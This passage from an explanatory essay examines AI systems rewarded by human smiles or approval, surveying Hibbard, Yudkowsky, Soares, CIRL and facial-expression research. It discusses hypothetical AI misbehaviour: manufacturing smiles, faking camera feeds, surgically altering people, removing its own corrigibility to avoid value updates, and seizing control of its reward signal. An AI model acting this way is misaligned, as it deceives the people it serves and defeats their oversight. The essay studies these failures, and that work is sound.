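figures. Replacing a person of 70 kilograms with a figure of 7 grams gives ten thousand times as many. Nothing in the goal tells the system to stop there, and the smallest things that can imitate a happy person have little or no moral worth. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the general pattern. When an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system that optimises it will often push the others to extreme values.

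Patching the goal doesn't remove this pressure. If the designers insist on real humans, the system can drug those people. If the designers forbid drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains directly. Soares gives a real, much smaller example of a search finding a route nobody had considered. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to produce an oscillating circuit. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines.

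All of this assumes a system that pursues its goal as far as it can. Soares himself calls systems that push less hard a promising line of research. The penalty that keeps a chat assistant close to its earlier behaviour is a modest version of that idea, and one reason rewarding today's assistants for smiles would not produce anything like a galaxy of animatronics.

A footnote in Soares's paper reports that Hibbard had since acknowledged the flaw, but Hibbard acknowledged a different one. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, admits that an AI rewarded for people's long-term satisfaction would modify the people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the claim about tiny smiling faces, and said that his admission made it moot. By 2012 Hibbard and Yudkowsky both thought that the reward would fail, but they disagreed about how. In Hibbard's version, the machine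 identifies people and their satisfaction correctly, but increases that satisfaction by changing the people. This is much closer to Yudkowsky's argument about manufactured smiles than to the one about categories.

### Manufactured agreement

Hibbard's 2004 design was meant to prevent misclassification by having people's agreement keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would arise with agreement, because the machine also needs a concept of people agreeing and can manufacture whatever fits that concept. In 2006 he suggested it might make tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" In 2008 he imagined a horde of things resembling programmers, all declaring that hydrogen atoms are happiness. Since hydrogen atoms are easy to make, the machine would then have an almost unlimited supply of reward.

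Hibbard had also offered several refinements. The machine should count a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it gains nothing by killing unhappy people. It should give unhappiness more weight than happiness, and it should model what makes each person happy in the long run. Yudkowsky compared this to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. The comparison was rude but not unreasonable, because he was objecting to how the machine would identify happiness, and these rules apply only after it has done so.

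His answer is less convincing about the period before the machine is powerful. While real people do the agreeing, they can tell it that neither a drawing nor a hydrogen atom is happy, and a machine that learns from them will get better. The design fails only if the machine can escape correction before it has learned enough. Soares describes how this might happen with a system that currently gives its highest ratings to outcomes full of animatronics. The system predicts that more training data would lower those ratings, and that it would then build fewer animatronics. That result scores badly on its current ratings, so it may remove the part of itself that learns from people. Soares wrote in 2015 that nobody had a complete proposal for preventing this.

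### Knowing what people meant without acting on it

Hibbard and Loosemore both argued that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to know what people meant. In 2013, Rob Bensinger, another of Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI, answered an early version of Loosemore's argument with a story about a genie. The genie understands a wish better than the person making it does, but has no interest in what that person meant.

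On this view, an AI's aims come from whatever its programmers built into it at the start, and learning more doesn't change them. The programmers can't use the finished machine's intelligence to design the first version, because that machine doesn't exist yet. They could tell the early system to adopt good values once it is clever enough to understand them, but it would have to interpret that instruction with its limited grasp of what good values are.

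The same goes for Loosemore's point about the programmers' protests. According to *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, Yudkowsky expects the machine to believe the people who object to the dopamine drip and to carry on anyway, which it can do without believing it is infallible.

Soares draws a comparison with people, who know that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but don't conclude that contraception is wrong. This shows that a mind can understand the process that made it without adopting that process's "purpose", but not how often training will produce such a mind. Natural selection never had the chance to favor people for respecting its "purpose", whereas developers can and do reward an assistant for doing what users meant.

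In 2013, Bensinger imagined programmers writing down a goal before their machine could understand it, whereas a language model already has the concept of a helpful answer before people start rating its answers. The problem of a machine being too simple to understand its instructions is therefore much less serious now. But a model could still understand the concept and aim at something else.

### The replies to Barnett

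That gap was the subject of a long argument in 2023, after Barnett claimed in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4 had made it much easier to specify what people value. Yudkowsky replied that the hard part had always been getting a particular set of values into the AI's preferences, and that the complexity of those values mattered because it made that step harder. He said that better predictions of what people would give a thumbs-up helped only as much as smoother ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that this missed his point, which was about specifying values rather than understanding them.

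GPT-4 could answer everyday moral questions, such as what to do if a friend is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, but Soares thought this was the easy part. The hard part was naming something that would remain good when a very powerful system optimised for it. He thought people's answers to moral dilemmas don't contain that information, and he didn't think ordinary people could supply it directly. Careful people might supply it indirectly, by specifying a process for working out what humanity would want.

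Another participant approached the matter through inductive bias. Let $W$ be the AI's model of the world, and let $K(g \mid W)$ be the number of bits needed to pick out a goal $g$ for someone who already has $W$. As the model improves, $K$ falls for the goal of serving users, which sounds like good news. But it also falls for the goal of pleasing them. If both goals do equally well in training, what matters is the difference

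$$K(g_{\text{serve}} \mid W) - K(g_{\text{please}} \mid W)$$

Suppose each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves the chance that the system learns it. If serving users takes three bits more than pleasing them, the system is eight times as likely to learn to please them, whether the goals take around ten bits or around a thousand. Only the difference in bits matters, so better understanding might not change the odds. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real model, so we can't conclude from this argument which goal is favoured.

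Some of Barnett's defenders questioned the distinction between predicting human preferences and having them. One asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 only predicts them, and what evidence would settle it. The question is fair, and the critics' answers relied largely on general differences between language models and brains. A year later Barnett restated the case in terms of behaviour. He wrote that theorists around 2015 had expected an AI to carry out a slightly wrong goal to its literal extreme, but that language models mostly do what their users mean.

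The participants also disagreed about what Yudkowsky had originally argued. One reviewer of Barnett's post insisted that *Magical Categories* is about categories, and not only about getting values into an AI's preferences. The essay supports the reviewer, because Yudkowsky wrote that the real problem of building a friendly AI is communicating the boundaries of categories like "good", which no training data can fully mark out. But he also wrote that a perfect concept of a smile would still lead to disaster, so his 2023 claim that understanding is not enough was not a new position.

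### If concepts turn out to be easy to learn

If Barnett and Hibbard are right that a capable system will easily learn what a happy person is, then the molecular smiley face example is wrong about what the system would recognize as happy. The count of 256 concepts would still be correct, but it would no longer be worrying, because the learner would have a strong bias towards the concepts people use.

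However, a model trained on a wide range of text learns the proxy, pleasing someone, just as well as the intended meaning, serving them. Labels that fit both concepts don't determine which one will guide the policy.

The problem of manufactured smiles remains even if the AI can tell smiles from happiness. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, commented on *Magical Categories* that a superintelligence might turn the world into happy faces if that were its goal, but would never do so because it had mistaken the faces for happy people. Yudkowsky replied that this counted against Hibbard's proposal. If the reward is for smiles, a machine that never confuses them with happiness will pursue the smiles.

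Designers who accept this can change what they reward. In *Happiness maximizer*, Yudkowsky writes that people tend to propose smiling faces first, then retreat to pleasure, happiness, true happiness, and finally "do what I mean", and that at each step they are less inclined to say the AI should "just" do it. Good concepts make the later proposals more practical than they were in 2008. The tax assistant's developers could ignore the woman's smile and reward the assistant whenever another model judges that the answer really served her. That model would probably judge ordinary answers well. Soares objects that it would also have to correctly judge answers that a stronger system had found by searching for whatever the judging model scores highest.

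## The case for treating reactions as evidence instead of reward

A doctor who presses on a patient's stomach watches for a wince because it helps locate the problem. Numbing the patient's face would prevent the wince but leave the problem untreated. The third position would have an AI treat people's reactions in the same way, as clues to aims it can't observe, and serve those aims.

Yudkowsky worried that an AI rewarded for smiles would manufacture them, since every forced smile would count as a success. Treating smiles as evidence removes that incentive, because forcing a smile only ruins it as evidence.

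### A reward the system cannot see

Cui and colleagues state the problem formally. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designers write down a reward function. Here the reward function $R^{\mathcal{H}}$ belongs to a human $\mathcal{H}$, and the system never sees it. The system sees reactions, and an observation function $\Xi$ connects them to what the person wants:

$$\Xi(x \mid s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots;\ R^{\mathcal{H}})$$

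This is the probability of reaction $x$, given the states $s$ the world has passed through, the system's actions $a$ and the person's hidden reward function. The system's task is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R^{\mathcal{H}}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

The reaction $x$ doesn't appear in the second formula, so it never counts as success in itself. It can still change the system's estimate of $R^{\mathcal{H}}$.

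Most of the difficulty is now in $\Xi$. Cui and colleagues point out that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and that people sometimes react late or in anticipation. The states they define therefore include anything about the person or the surroundings that affects the reaction. If the woman with the tax question smiles because of a joke on the radio, a system with a good $\Xi$ would learn little about its answer from her smile.

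This approach also separates what she wants from whether she got it. Suppose she wants to keep as much money as the law allows. Her reactions over many conversations can reveal that aim, but whether her desk is deductible depends on tax law, which the system can look up.

### What one smile is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how a system would use a smile as evidence. The assistant has done something for the woman, and it thinks there is a 0.5 chance that she liked it. If she did, she smiles with probability 0.8. If she is frustrated, she still smiles with probability 0.6, because people often smile when something goes wrong. She smiles, and Bayes' rule gives

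$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{smile}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5} \approx 0.57$$

Her smile raises the estimate only from 0.5 to 0.57, because frustrated people smile nearly as often as pleased ones. If she hadn't smiled, the estimate would have fallen to 0.33. Before seeing her reaction, the assistant expects a smile with 70 percent probability, so its average estimate afterward is $0.7 \times 0.57 + 0.3 \times 0.33 \approx 0.5$, the same as where it started. An assistant that reasons correctly can't plan to raise its own estimate, because the possible increases and decreases, weighted by their probabilities, average to zero.

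Her reaction is still useful. Suppose repeating the action is worth 1 if she liked it and −1 if she didn't, while doing nothing is worth 0. Before seeing her face, the assistant expects to gain nothing by repeating the action. After a smile it expects to gain about 0.14, and without one it does nothing. It sees a smile 70 percent of the time, so looking at her face is worth about 0.1.

Now suppose the assistant can force a smile, for instance by feeding the camera an old recording. The smile appears whether or not she liked what the assistant did, so the estimate stays at 0.5 and the assistant loses the 0.1 it would have gained by seeing her real reaction. It therefore has no reason to force a smile, even if doing so takes little effort. An assistant that earned one point per smile would have a reason to force one, since that earns 1 point and leaving her alone earns 0.7 on average.

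The assistant loses this protection if its model of her reactions leaves out forcing. It would then treat each forced smile as spontaneous and multiply the odds that she liked what it did by 0.8/0.6. After ten forced smiles, those odds would be about 18 to 1, or a probability of about 0.95.

An assistant that doesn't know it can cause smiles would reach this conclusion only by accident. A more dangerous assistant knows how to cause smiles when it plans, but doesn't account for having caused them when it interprets them. If it also judges plans by what it will believe afterwards, it will again maximise smiles.

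### Helping someone whose aims are unknown

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, assuming that people act more or less in line with what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, saw two problems with giving a robot the reward function it infers. First, a robot that learns from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee shouldn't end up wanting coffee itself. Second, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible while a robot watches isn't teaching it very well. Explaining the steps and showing the robot where the spare coffee is would help more.

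Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the situation as a game between a human and a robot. The human knows their own aims, represented by a parameter $\theta$, while the robot starts with a range of possibilities for $\theta$. On each turn, both players act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward, $R(s, a^{H}, a^{R}; \theta)$. The human therefore gains by teaching and the robot by learning, although nobody has programmed either of them to do so. They prove that both players can act optimally using only the current state of the world and the robot's belief about $\theta$. So once the robot has used a smile to update its belief, the smile has no further value to it.

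In one example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta = 0.51$, so she barely prefers paperclips. If she ignores how the robot will respond, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers paperclips and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that infers she values the two almost equally makes 50 of each, worth 50.

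Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect people to depart from their natural behaviour to teach. This probably applies to faces too. Someone who knows that the assistant learns from her expressions may exaggerate a frown to make a point, and a system that treats the frown as involuntary will overestimate how upset she is. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve these games that doesn't assume the human is rational. In its solutions to larger games, the human teaches and the robot interprets the behaviour as teaching. But the human's behaviour is computed as part of the solution, and real people may not teach as well.

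Stuart Russell, who co-wrote both papers, based his 2019 book *Human Compatible* on this idea. The book proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain about what they are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them.

### Reactions as choices

To learn from a thumbs-down or a shove, a robot needs some way to connect it to what the person wants. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general recipe. The designers list what else the person could have done and work out what each option would have meant for the robot's behaviour. They then assume that people tend to pick the options that suit them:

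$$P(c \mid r) \propto \exp\big(\beta \, r(\psi(c))\big)$$

Here $c$ is the person's choice, $\psi(c)$ is the robot behaviour it corresponds to, and $r$ is a candidate for the person's reward function. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably people choose what is best for them, and when it is zero they choose at random. For example, if someone switches a robot off in a panic when they could have left it running, the robot can infer that they preferred it to stop where it was, and it can avoid similar situations in future.

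Jeon and colleagues apply the recipe to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it did compared with what they expected, so they treat a thumbs-up as a choice of what the robot did and a thumbs-down as a choice of what the person had expected instead. Suppose a tax answer is worth 2 to the woman and $\beta$ is 1. If she expected an answer worth 1, she gives a thumbs-up with probability 0.73. If she expected one worth 4, the probability falls to 0.12 for the same answer. An assistant rewarded for each thumbs-up could therefore do well by keeping her expectations low, while one that used ratings as evidence would take her expectations into account.

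This approach suits smiles less well, because people don't choose most of their expressions. Jeon and colleagues accept that it won't cover every kind of feedback, and they warn that designers may guess wrongly about which options a person had in mind. Cui and colleagues' observation function doesn't require the smile to be a choice, but using it requires finding out how people's expressions depend on what they want.

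Designers who simply add up feedback are also interpreting it. Cederborg (2017), in *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers*, describes an experiment in which a learner moved to a bad location and then returned to where it started. People tended to reward the return more than they punished the mistake. A learner that maximised rewards minus punishments could therefore score well by repeating the mistake and the return, which is not what its teachers meant.

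Cederborg also suggests a test for designers who are unsure what they want. If a teacher gives mostly positive feedback and stops once the learner has finished learning, the learner could collect more feedback by learning slowly. Designers who would call that a failure probably never wanted the learner to maximise feedback. Cederborg thinks the same doubt applies to maximising smiles minus frowns, though he says researchers would need to study facial expressions separately, because people may not use them the way they use buttons.

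### Hibbard's second answer

Hibbard came to a similar view after admitting that his AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. His *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) illustrates the problem with a drawing of an AI that is rewarded for helping a man with his work, then operates on his brain so that the reward comes whether it helps him or not.

Part of his solution was to stop basing the AI's goal on what it observes. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations, and argued that an agent rewarded through its observations would choose to use it. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replied with an example about his dogs. They were out of sight, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and were reasonably happy. He cared about the dogs themselves, as he pictured them, and not about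 any sight or sound of them. He proposed giving an AI a goal of the same kind:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

The history $h$ contains everything the agent has done and observed, $q$ is the model of the world it has learned, and $z$ is one possible course of events in that model. If the tax assistant plays its camera a recording of a smile, $h$ includes that action, so the assistant has no reason to think that the woman is any happier. Hibbard supported this argument with two simple examples but did not prove it for agents in general.

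Such an agent could still gain by really changing people. Hibbard's later 2012 paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, therefore divides the work between two agents. One only learns a model of the world, including every person in it. It learns partly by observing people's conversations with many less capable assistants, each of which talks to only one person. The other agent acts in the world. It evaluates a possible future by using its model of each person to rate that future from 0 to 1.

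If the ratings of a possible future come from people as they would be in that future, the agent can get high ratings by making them easy to please. In Hibbard's design, the ratings come from the agent's model of people as they are now. A simulated present-day person explores a simulation of the future, then rates it.

His book expresses this as a utility function with three arguments, $u(h_m, h_x, h')$. The agent learned its model from the history $h_m$, $h'$ is the future it is considering, and $h_x$ sets the moment from which people judge that future. If $h_x = h'$, people the AI has altered would judge their own alteration. Hibbard sets $h_x = h_m$, so people judge the alteration before it happens.

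Suppose the AI could either give the woman good tax advice or operate on her brain so that any advice delights her. After the operation she would rate her life at 1, but now she might rate that future at 0.1. If she would rate the future with good advice at 0.7 both now and later, the AI operates when it uses her later ratings ($h_x = h'$) and gives good advice when it uses her current ones ($h_x = h_m$).

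Similarly, Hibbard has the agent use the same list of raters for every future it compares, so it gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please. He also keeps his earlier rule that the dead count as 0.

Hibbard didn't want to lock in people's values forever, since nobody would want today's world run on the prejudices of past centuries. His agent relearns people's values from time to time. This brings back the problem Soares described, because an agent that serves today's values may try to prevent an update that would change its goal. Hibbard makes relearning part of the agent's definition, so the agent doesn't choose whether to do it. A later chapter proposes another design to keep the agent from removing such updates.

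Hibbard admitted that he couldn't prove the design avoids all unintended behaviour, but he argued that it would not cause human extinction, because every sane person would rate extinction close to 0. That is plausible if the simulated people are accurate and notice what is wrong with a future, but they may miss subtler harms. A woman who can't tell that her tax answer is wrong today might also miss the mistake in a simulation. Hibbard also said that calculating exact results would take more resources than the universe has.

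The 2012 paper won a safety prize from the institute that later became MIRI. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), Hibbard matched his design to Russell's three principles and called the agreement a form of vindication. He also regretted that the 2012 paper hadn't cited any work on inverse reinforcement learning.

### Separating what people want from their mistakes

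A system that learns from reactions needs a model of how people's aims lead to what they do, including how they make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that it can't learn this model from behaviour alone.

They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns what the person wants into what the person does. The planner includes all of the person's biases and errors. The system sees only the resulting behaviour $\pi$, where

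$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any behaviour $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, some planner produces $\pi$ when given $R$. For example, a planner could ignore $R$ and always produce $\pi$. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the system can predict everything they will do.

Take the woman who smiles at a confident but wrong tax answer. Each of these descriptions predicts the same smile:

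| What she wants | How that leads to her smile |
|---|---|
| To keep what the law allows | She trusts confident answers and misses the mistake |
| To hear that her desk is deductible | She reacts exactly in line with what she wants |
| Nothing in particular | She smiles at confident answers whatever she wants |
| To lose money | She reacts as if she wanted the opposite |

The designers intend the description in the top row. But a system that assumes people make no mistakes will conclude that she wants to hear that her desk is deductible, and will tell her so, just as it would if it were rewarded for her smiles. So a system that treats reactions as evidence can still learn a proxy if its model of people is wrong.

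Learners usually prefer simple explanations when too many fit. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any pair of planner and reward function that produces $\pi$ must contain nearly all the information in $\pi$. Assuming that the person wants exactly what she does adds very little more. A realistic pair needs much more detail, such as how far an irrelevant number sways what people will pay, and why it sways them more for chocolate than for wine. Preferring simplicity therefore favours the unrealistic descriptions. A realistic description and its opposite are also almost equally simple, because reversing both what she wants and how she pursues it takes only a few extra symbols.

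Some parts of this argument are stronger than others. The proof that behaviour fits any reward function is very short and hard to dispute. The claim that unrealistic descriptions are among the simplest assumes a reasonable programming language, and nobody has settled what counts as reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic descriptions are much more complex, based mainly on psychological examples and the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality.

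The feedback signal itself raises a similar problem. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* considers an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes. People give it a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something in the world, and it has to work out what that is. It may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can prove it wrong. The agent then has a reason to take control of the reward. In his book, Russell advises giving every logically possible preference at least a little probability, which would include a preference for the reward being sent. Because evidence can't rule that preference out, the agent has to consider it unlikely from the start.

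### How much the system has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann remained hopeful despite their result. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree, so they must share some assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations that observation alone didn't teach them. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small number of them would let a system infer the rest from data.

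The taxi experiment by Cui and colleagues relied on one such assumption, that observers whose pay depends on the taxi's earnings want it to earn more. Knowing what the observers wanted, the researchers could learn how people's faces respond when things go well or badly.

Recordings of the faces of people whose aims are unknown couldn't have provided this. Suppose an assistant sees smiles after 70 percent of its answers. Perhaps people liked half of the answers and smiled with the earlier probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, or perhaps they disliked every answer and smiled 70 percent of the time out of politeness. A million more recordings would only make the 70 percent estimate more precise. Knowing people's aims can help distinguish these cases, if people react to a tax answer roughly as they react to a taxi.

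Language models may supply many normative assumptions at once, because they learn from text in which people call each other mistaken, polite or in denial. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that such judgements vary between cultures, and that even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. A system that relies on these judgements therefore adopts particular people's view of what counts as a mistake.

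An assistant can avoid becoming overconfident about a polite person's reactions without knowing that she is polite, as long as it considers the possibility. Suppose the woman smiles nine times in ten whatever she thinks, but the assistant assumes she smiles with probability 0.8 when she likes its help and 0.6 when she doesn't. It starts out 50 percent sure that she likes a certain kind of help, gives it to her 20 times, and sees 18 smiles. It is now 98 percent sure that she likes this help, even if she dislikes it. If it had also started with an even chance that she smiles nine times in ten regardless, the same 18 smiles would have raised its estimate to only 59 percent.

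Designers won't think of every such possibility. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with the wrong model of people may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. More data can then make matters worse. If the woman kept smiling at the same rate, an assistant whose model left out politeness would become more and more certain that she liked its help.

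## How much of the intended meaning a reaction carries

In an earlier example, the woman smiled with probability 0.8 if she liked what the assistant did and 0.6 if it frustrated her. Suppose both are equally likely beforehand, and an observer sees only whether she smiles. The observer's best rule is to guess that she liked it when she smiles and that she didn't when she doesn't. The rule is right with probability

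$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$$

No observer, however intelligent, can be right more than 60 percent of the time on this evidence. A more intelligent observer can make better use of the context, such as the conversation or the joke on the radio, but it can't get more information from a smile than the smile contains. Hibbard expected a superintelligent machine to recognise expressions more accurately than any person, but a machine that did so might still be wrong four times in ten.

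Many reactions carry more information than one. Suppose a hundred people get the same answer and either all like it or all dislike it. The observer would expect about 80 smiles if they like it and 60 if they dislike it, and could tell which is true about 99 percent of the time. But if all hundred believe the same wrong tax answer, the observer can learn from their smiles that they liked it, not whether it was right.

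### What faces reveal about feelings

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed research on how much facial movements reveal about anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They tested what they call the common view, that each emotion has a distinctive pattern of facial movements that other people can use to identify it. On this view, the pattern for happiness is the Duchenne smile, which lifts the corners of the mouth, raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes.

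The largest summary in Barrett and colleagues' review combines 76 studies with 4,487 participants. In a typical study, experimenters show people something meant to cause an emotion, check what they feel and record their faces. On average, the expected expression appeared in 22 percent of emotional episodes, with a range of 11 to 35 percent for individual emotions. The strength of the expression correlated with the measure of emotion at 0.31 on average. Squaring that gives about 0.1, so differences in expression account for roughly a tenth of the differences in measured emotion. That is better than chance, but Barrett and colleagues conclude that it is too weak to justify inferring someone's emotional state from these expressions.

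The 22 percent figure mainly shows that a missing expression is weak evidence that the emotion is absent. Suppose only people who feel an emotion make the expected face, and a system starts with a probability of 0.5 that someone feels it. If the face doesn't appear, the probability falls only to 0.44.

To interpret a facial expression, the system needs data on how often people make it without feeling the emotion, and most studies don't report this. If people who don't feel the emotion make the expression 2 percent of the time, seeing it raises the estimated probability that someone does feel it from 0.5 to 0.92. If the rate is 20 percent, the probability rises only to 0.52.

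Mismatches between smiles and happiness are probably not rare. People can produce a Duchenne smile on purpose when they aren't happy, and they often smile this way to show submission or friendliness. Barrett and colleagues also describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other produced a Duchenne smile. Interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

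*Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences* (Candon, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that people also smile at a robot's mistakes, where one might expect surprise or disapproval. Frustrated smiles may still differ from delighted ones in how they develop over time. Mohammed Hoque, Daniel McDuff and Rosalind Picard, whose work Cui and colleagues cite, studied those patterns as a way to tell the two apart. A reaction model given only a still image would lack that information.

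### Emotional expressions or social signals

The judo result fits Alan Fridlund's behavioural ecology view. As Stark and Hoey (2021) explain in *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, this theory treats expressions as displays that always have some social purpose and provide no evidence of a person's inner state. On this view, the woman's smile might encourage the assistant to go on, whatever she feels about its answer.

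The rival theory of basic emotions, associated with the psychologist Paul Ekman, holds that certain emotions have typical expressions that people around the world share. Its defenders accept that expressions vary, and they attribute the larger differences to cultural rules about what to show, people's efforts to control their expressions, and local "dialects" of expression. The two sides therefore disagree about how much expressions vary and why. Even if the defenders are right, an AI would still have to detect when someone was following a rule of politeness.

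*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* provides the best evidence that faces reveal a good deal about feelings. It analyses 45,231 videos of people's reactions, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan. Using neural networks, the study identified at least 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish what people experienced, despite very large differences between individuals. This is compatible with the weak results in the review by Barrett and colleagues, because most of the studies they reviewed looked for one expected expression per emotion, while a neural network can use any facial movement that helps distinguish feelings. A reaction model could do the same, so the 22 percent figure probably understates what it could learn from a face.

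Happiness is also one of the easier emotions to recognise, at least when people try to show it. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 kinds of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity.

Culture adds another source of error, particularly when annotators label strangers' faces. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports little evidence that the Hadza, who live in Tanzania, perceive emotions in faces in the supposedly universal way. Barrett and colleagues add that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Ekman's tradition links to fear. These results concern how people interpret faces, but Barrett and colleagues found no study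 that systematically measured the spontaneous expressions of people in remote societies while they felt an emotion.

### Watching the taxi

All of this research links facial expressions to feelings, but the designers want to know whether the answer helped the woman. Cui and colleagues trained a network to link facial expressions directly to outcomes, without identifying feelings first.

The researchers tied their 17 observers' pay to the simulated taxi's earnings and took other steps to make the observers care about it. Each observer practised driving the taxi, received $12 in poker chips to exchange later for a gift card, and spent $4 to lease a taxi for each of three sessions. Observers also chose their vehicle, though the choice changed only its appearance. The taxi headed at random for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, and sometimes switched targets on the way, because the researchers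 thought that breaking people's expectations would produce more reactions.

Six of the authors first tried to read the faces themselves. Each watched one episode from every observer, with coloured masks hiding what the taxi had hit or picked up, and then ranked the three kinds of event from best to worst. Three events make three pairs, so the researchers could score each ranking as

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{3}$$

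A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing averages 0. The six authors averaged 0.21, which means they put about 60 percent of pairs in the right order. The best author scored 0.57, or 78 percent, the only result that remained statistically significant after correcting for testing six people. One did worse than chance. The faces therefore contained useful information that most of the authors failed to extract, so a machine could do better than the average person.

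The trained network beat chance on held-out episodes, one from each observer, with $p = 0.0024$. Guessing would rarely do so well, but the p-value doesn't show how accurate the network was. The network had trained on other episodes from the same people. On a related test, it generally did badly with the observers whom the authors had found hard to read, which suggests that some faces revealed less.

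In a live test with ten new people, the taxi started with no information about which of the six possible rankings was right, updated its estimates from their reactions and drove accordingly. In seven of the ten sessions, the system ended up favouring rewards that lead to optimal behaviour. That behaviour requires putting passengers first, which two of the six rankings do, so a system that picked a ranking at random would succeed in seven or more sessions only about 2 percent of the time. The system reached high confidence in those rankings in only three sessions.

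Because of the pandemic, the researchers had to run this test in their homes with friends, who received no pay and no practice drive. Cui and colleagues suspect these conditions made the results worse. The test also gives some evidence that the method can work without paying people for the taxi's success, though the friends may have wanted the taxi to do well anyway.

Fourteen of the original observers also watched a robot arm sort rubbish. They earned $2 for each can it put in the recycling bin and lost $1 for any other object. Cui and colleagues adapted the network they had trained on taxi reactions, averaged its scores across the observers and used them to rank eight robot trajectories. The ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the true one ($p = 0.034$). Some of what the network learned therefore carried over to a new task, but with only eight trajectories, a few changes in the ranking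 would alter the correlation a lot. The network had also already been trained on these observers' faces, and they again had money at stake.

### What the taxi faces left out

Cui and colleagues recorded the gestures of people watching a taxi that earned them $6 per passenger. Smiles made up a large share of these gestures, yet they had no strong link with good or bad events, even though the observers had money at stake. Nods tended to follow good events and frowning eyebrows bad ones. Several earlier systems had treated every smile as positive feedback. A taxi rewarded that way would have learned very little about picking up passengers.

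The faces also revealed little about how bad an event was. Most gestures followed much the same pattern whether the taxi hit a roadblock, which cost $1, or a parked car, which cost $5. Cui and colleagues also tested the system with six different starting beliefs, and it had the most trouble recovering from a strong but mistaken belief about which of these two events was worse.

Cui and colleagues also tried to predict whether the taxi had chosen the best available action, and how valuable and how surprising its choice was. None of these models did better than always predicting the average. They suspect that the labels partly caused this, because two nearly identical moments of video could have different labels. The success with the three events may therefore not extend to judging decisions, which the tax assistant's designers would need.

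The tied incentives made the labels trustworthy, but they also limit what the experiment shows. Unlike the woman with the tax question, the observers could see at once whether they had won or lost. They were mostly computer science students, with an average age of 20, and their only task was to watch.

### Approval from 498 faces

Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, studied a far larger and more varied group. Visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam trained a computer character to play a version of *Super Mario Bros.* by pressing one key to approve of what it did and another to disapprove, while a camera recorded their faces. The researchers kept the data of 498 people aged 6 to 72. They trained a neural network to predict, from two seconds of video around a keypress, which key the person had pressed, and tested it only on people it had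 not seen in training.

Some visitors heard that their facial expressions would also help train the character, which wasn't true. Some saw a leaderboard comparing them with relatives or friends who were training characters in the same room.

| Condition | Accuracy from faces | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 66% | 50% |
| Told that expressions counted | 70% | 51% |
| Leaderboard | 73% | 50% |
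| Told that expressions counted, and leaderboard | 78% | 51% |

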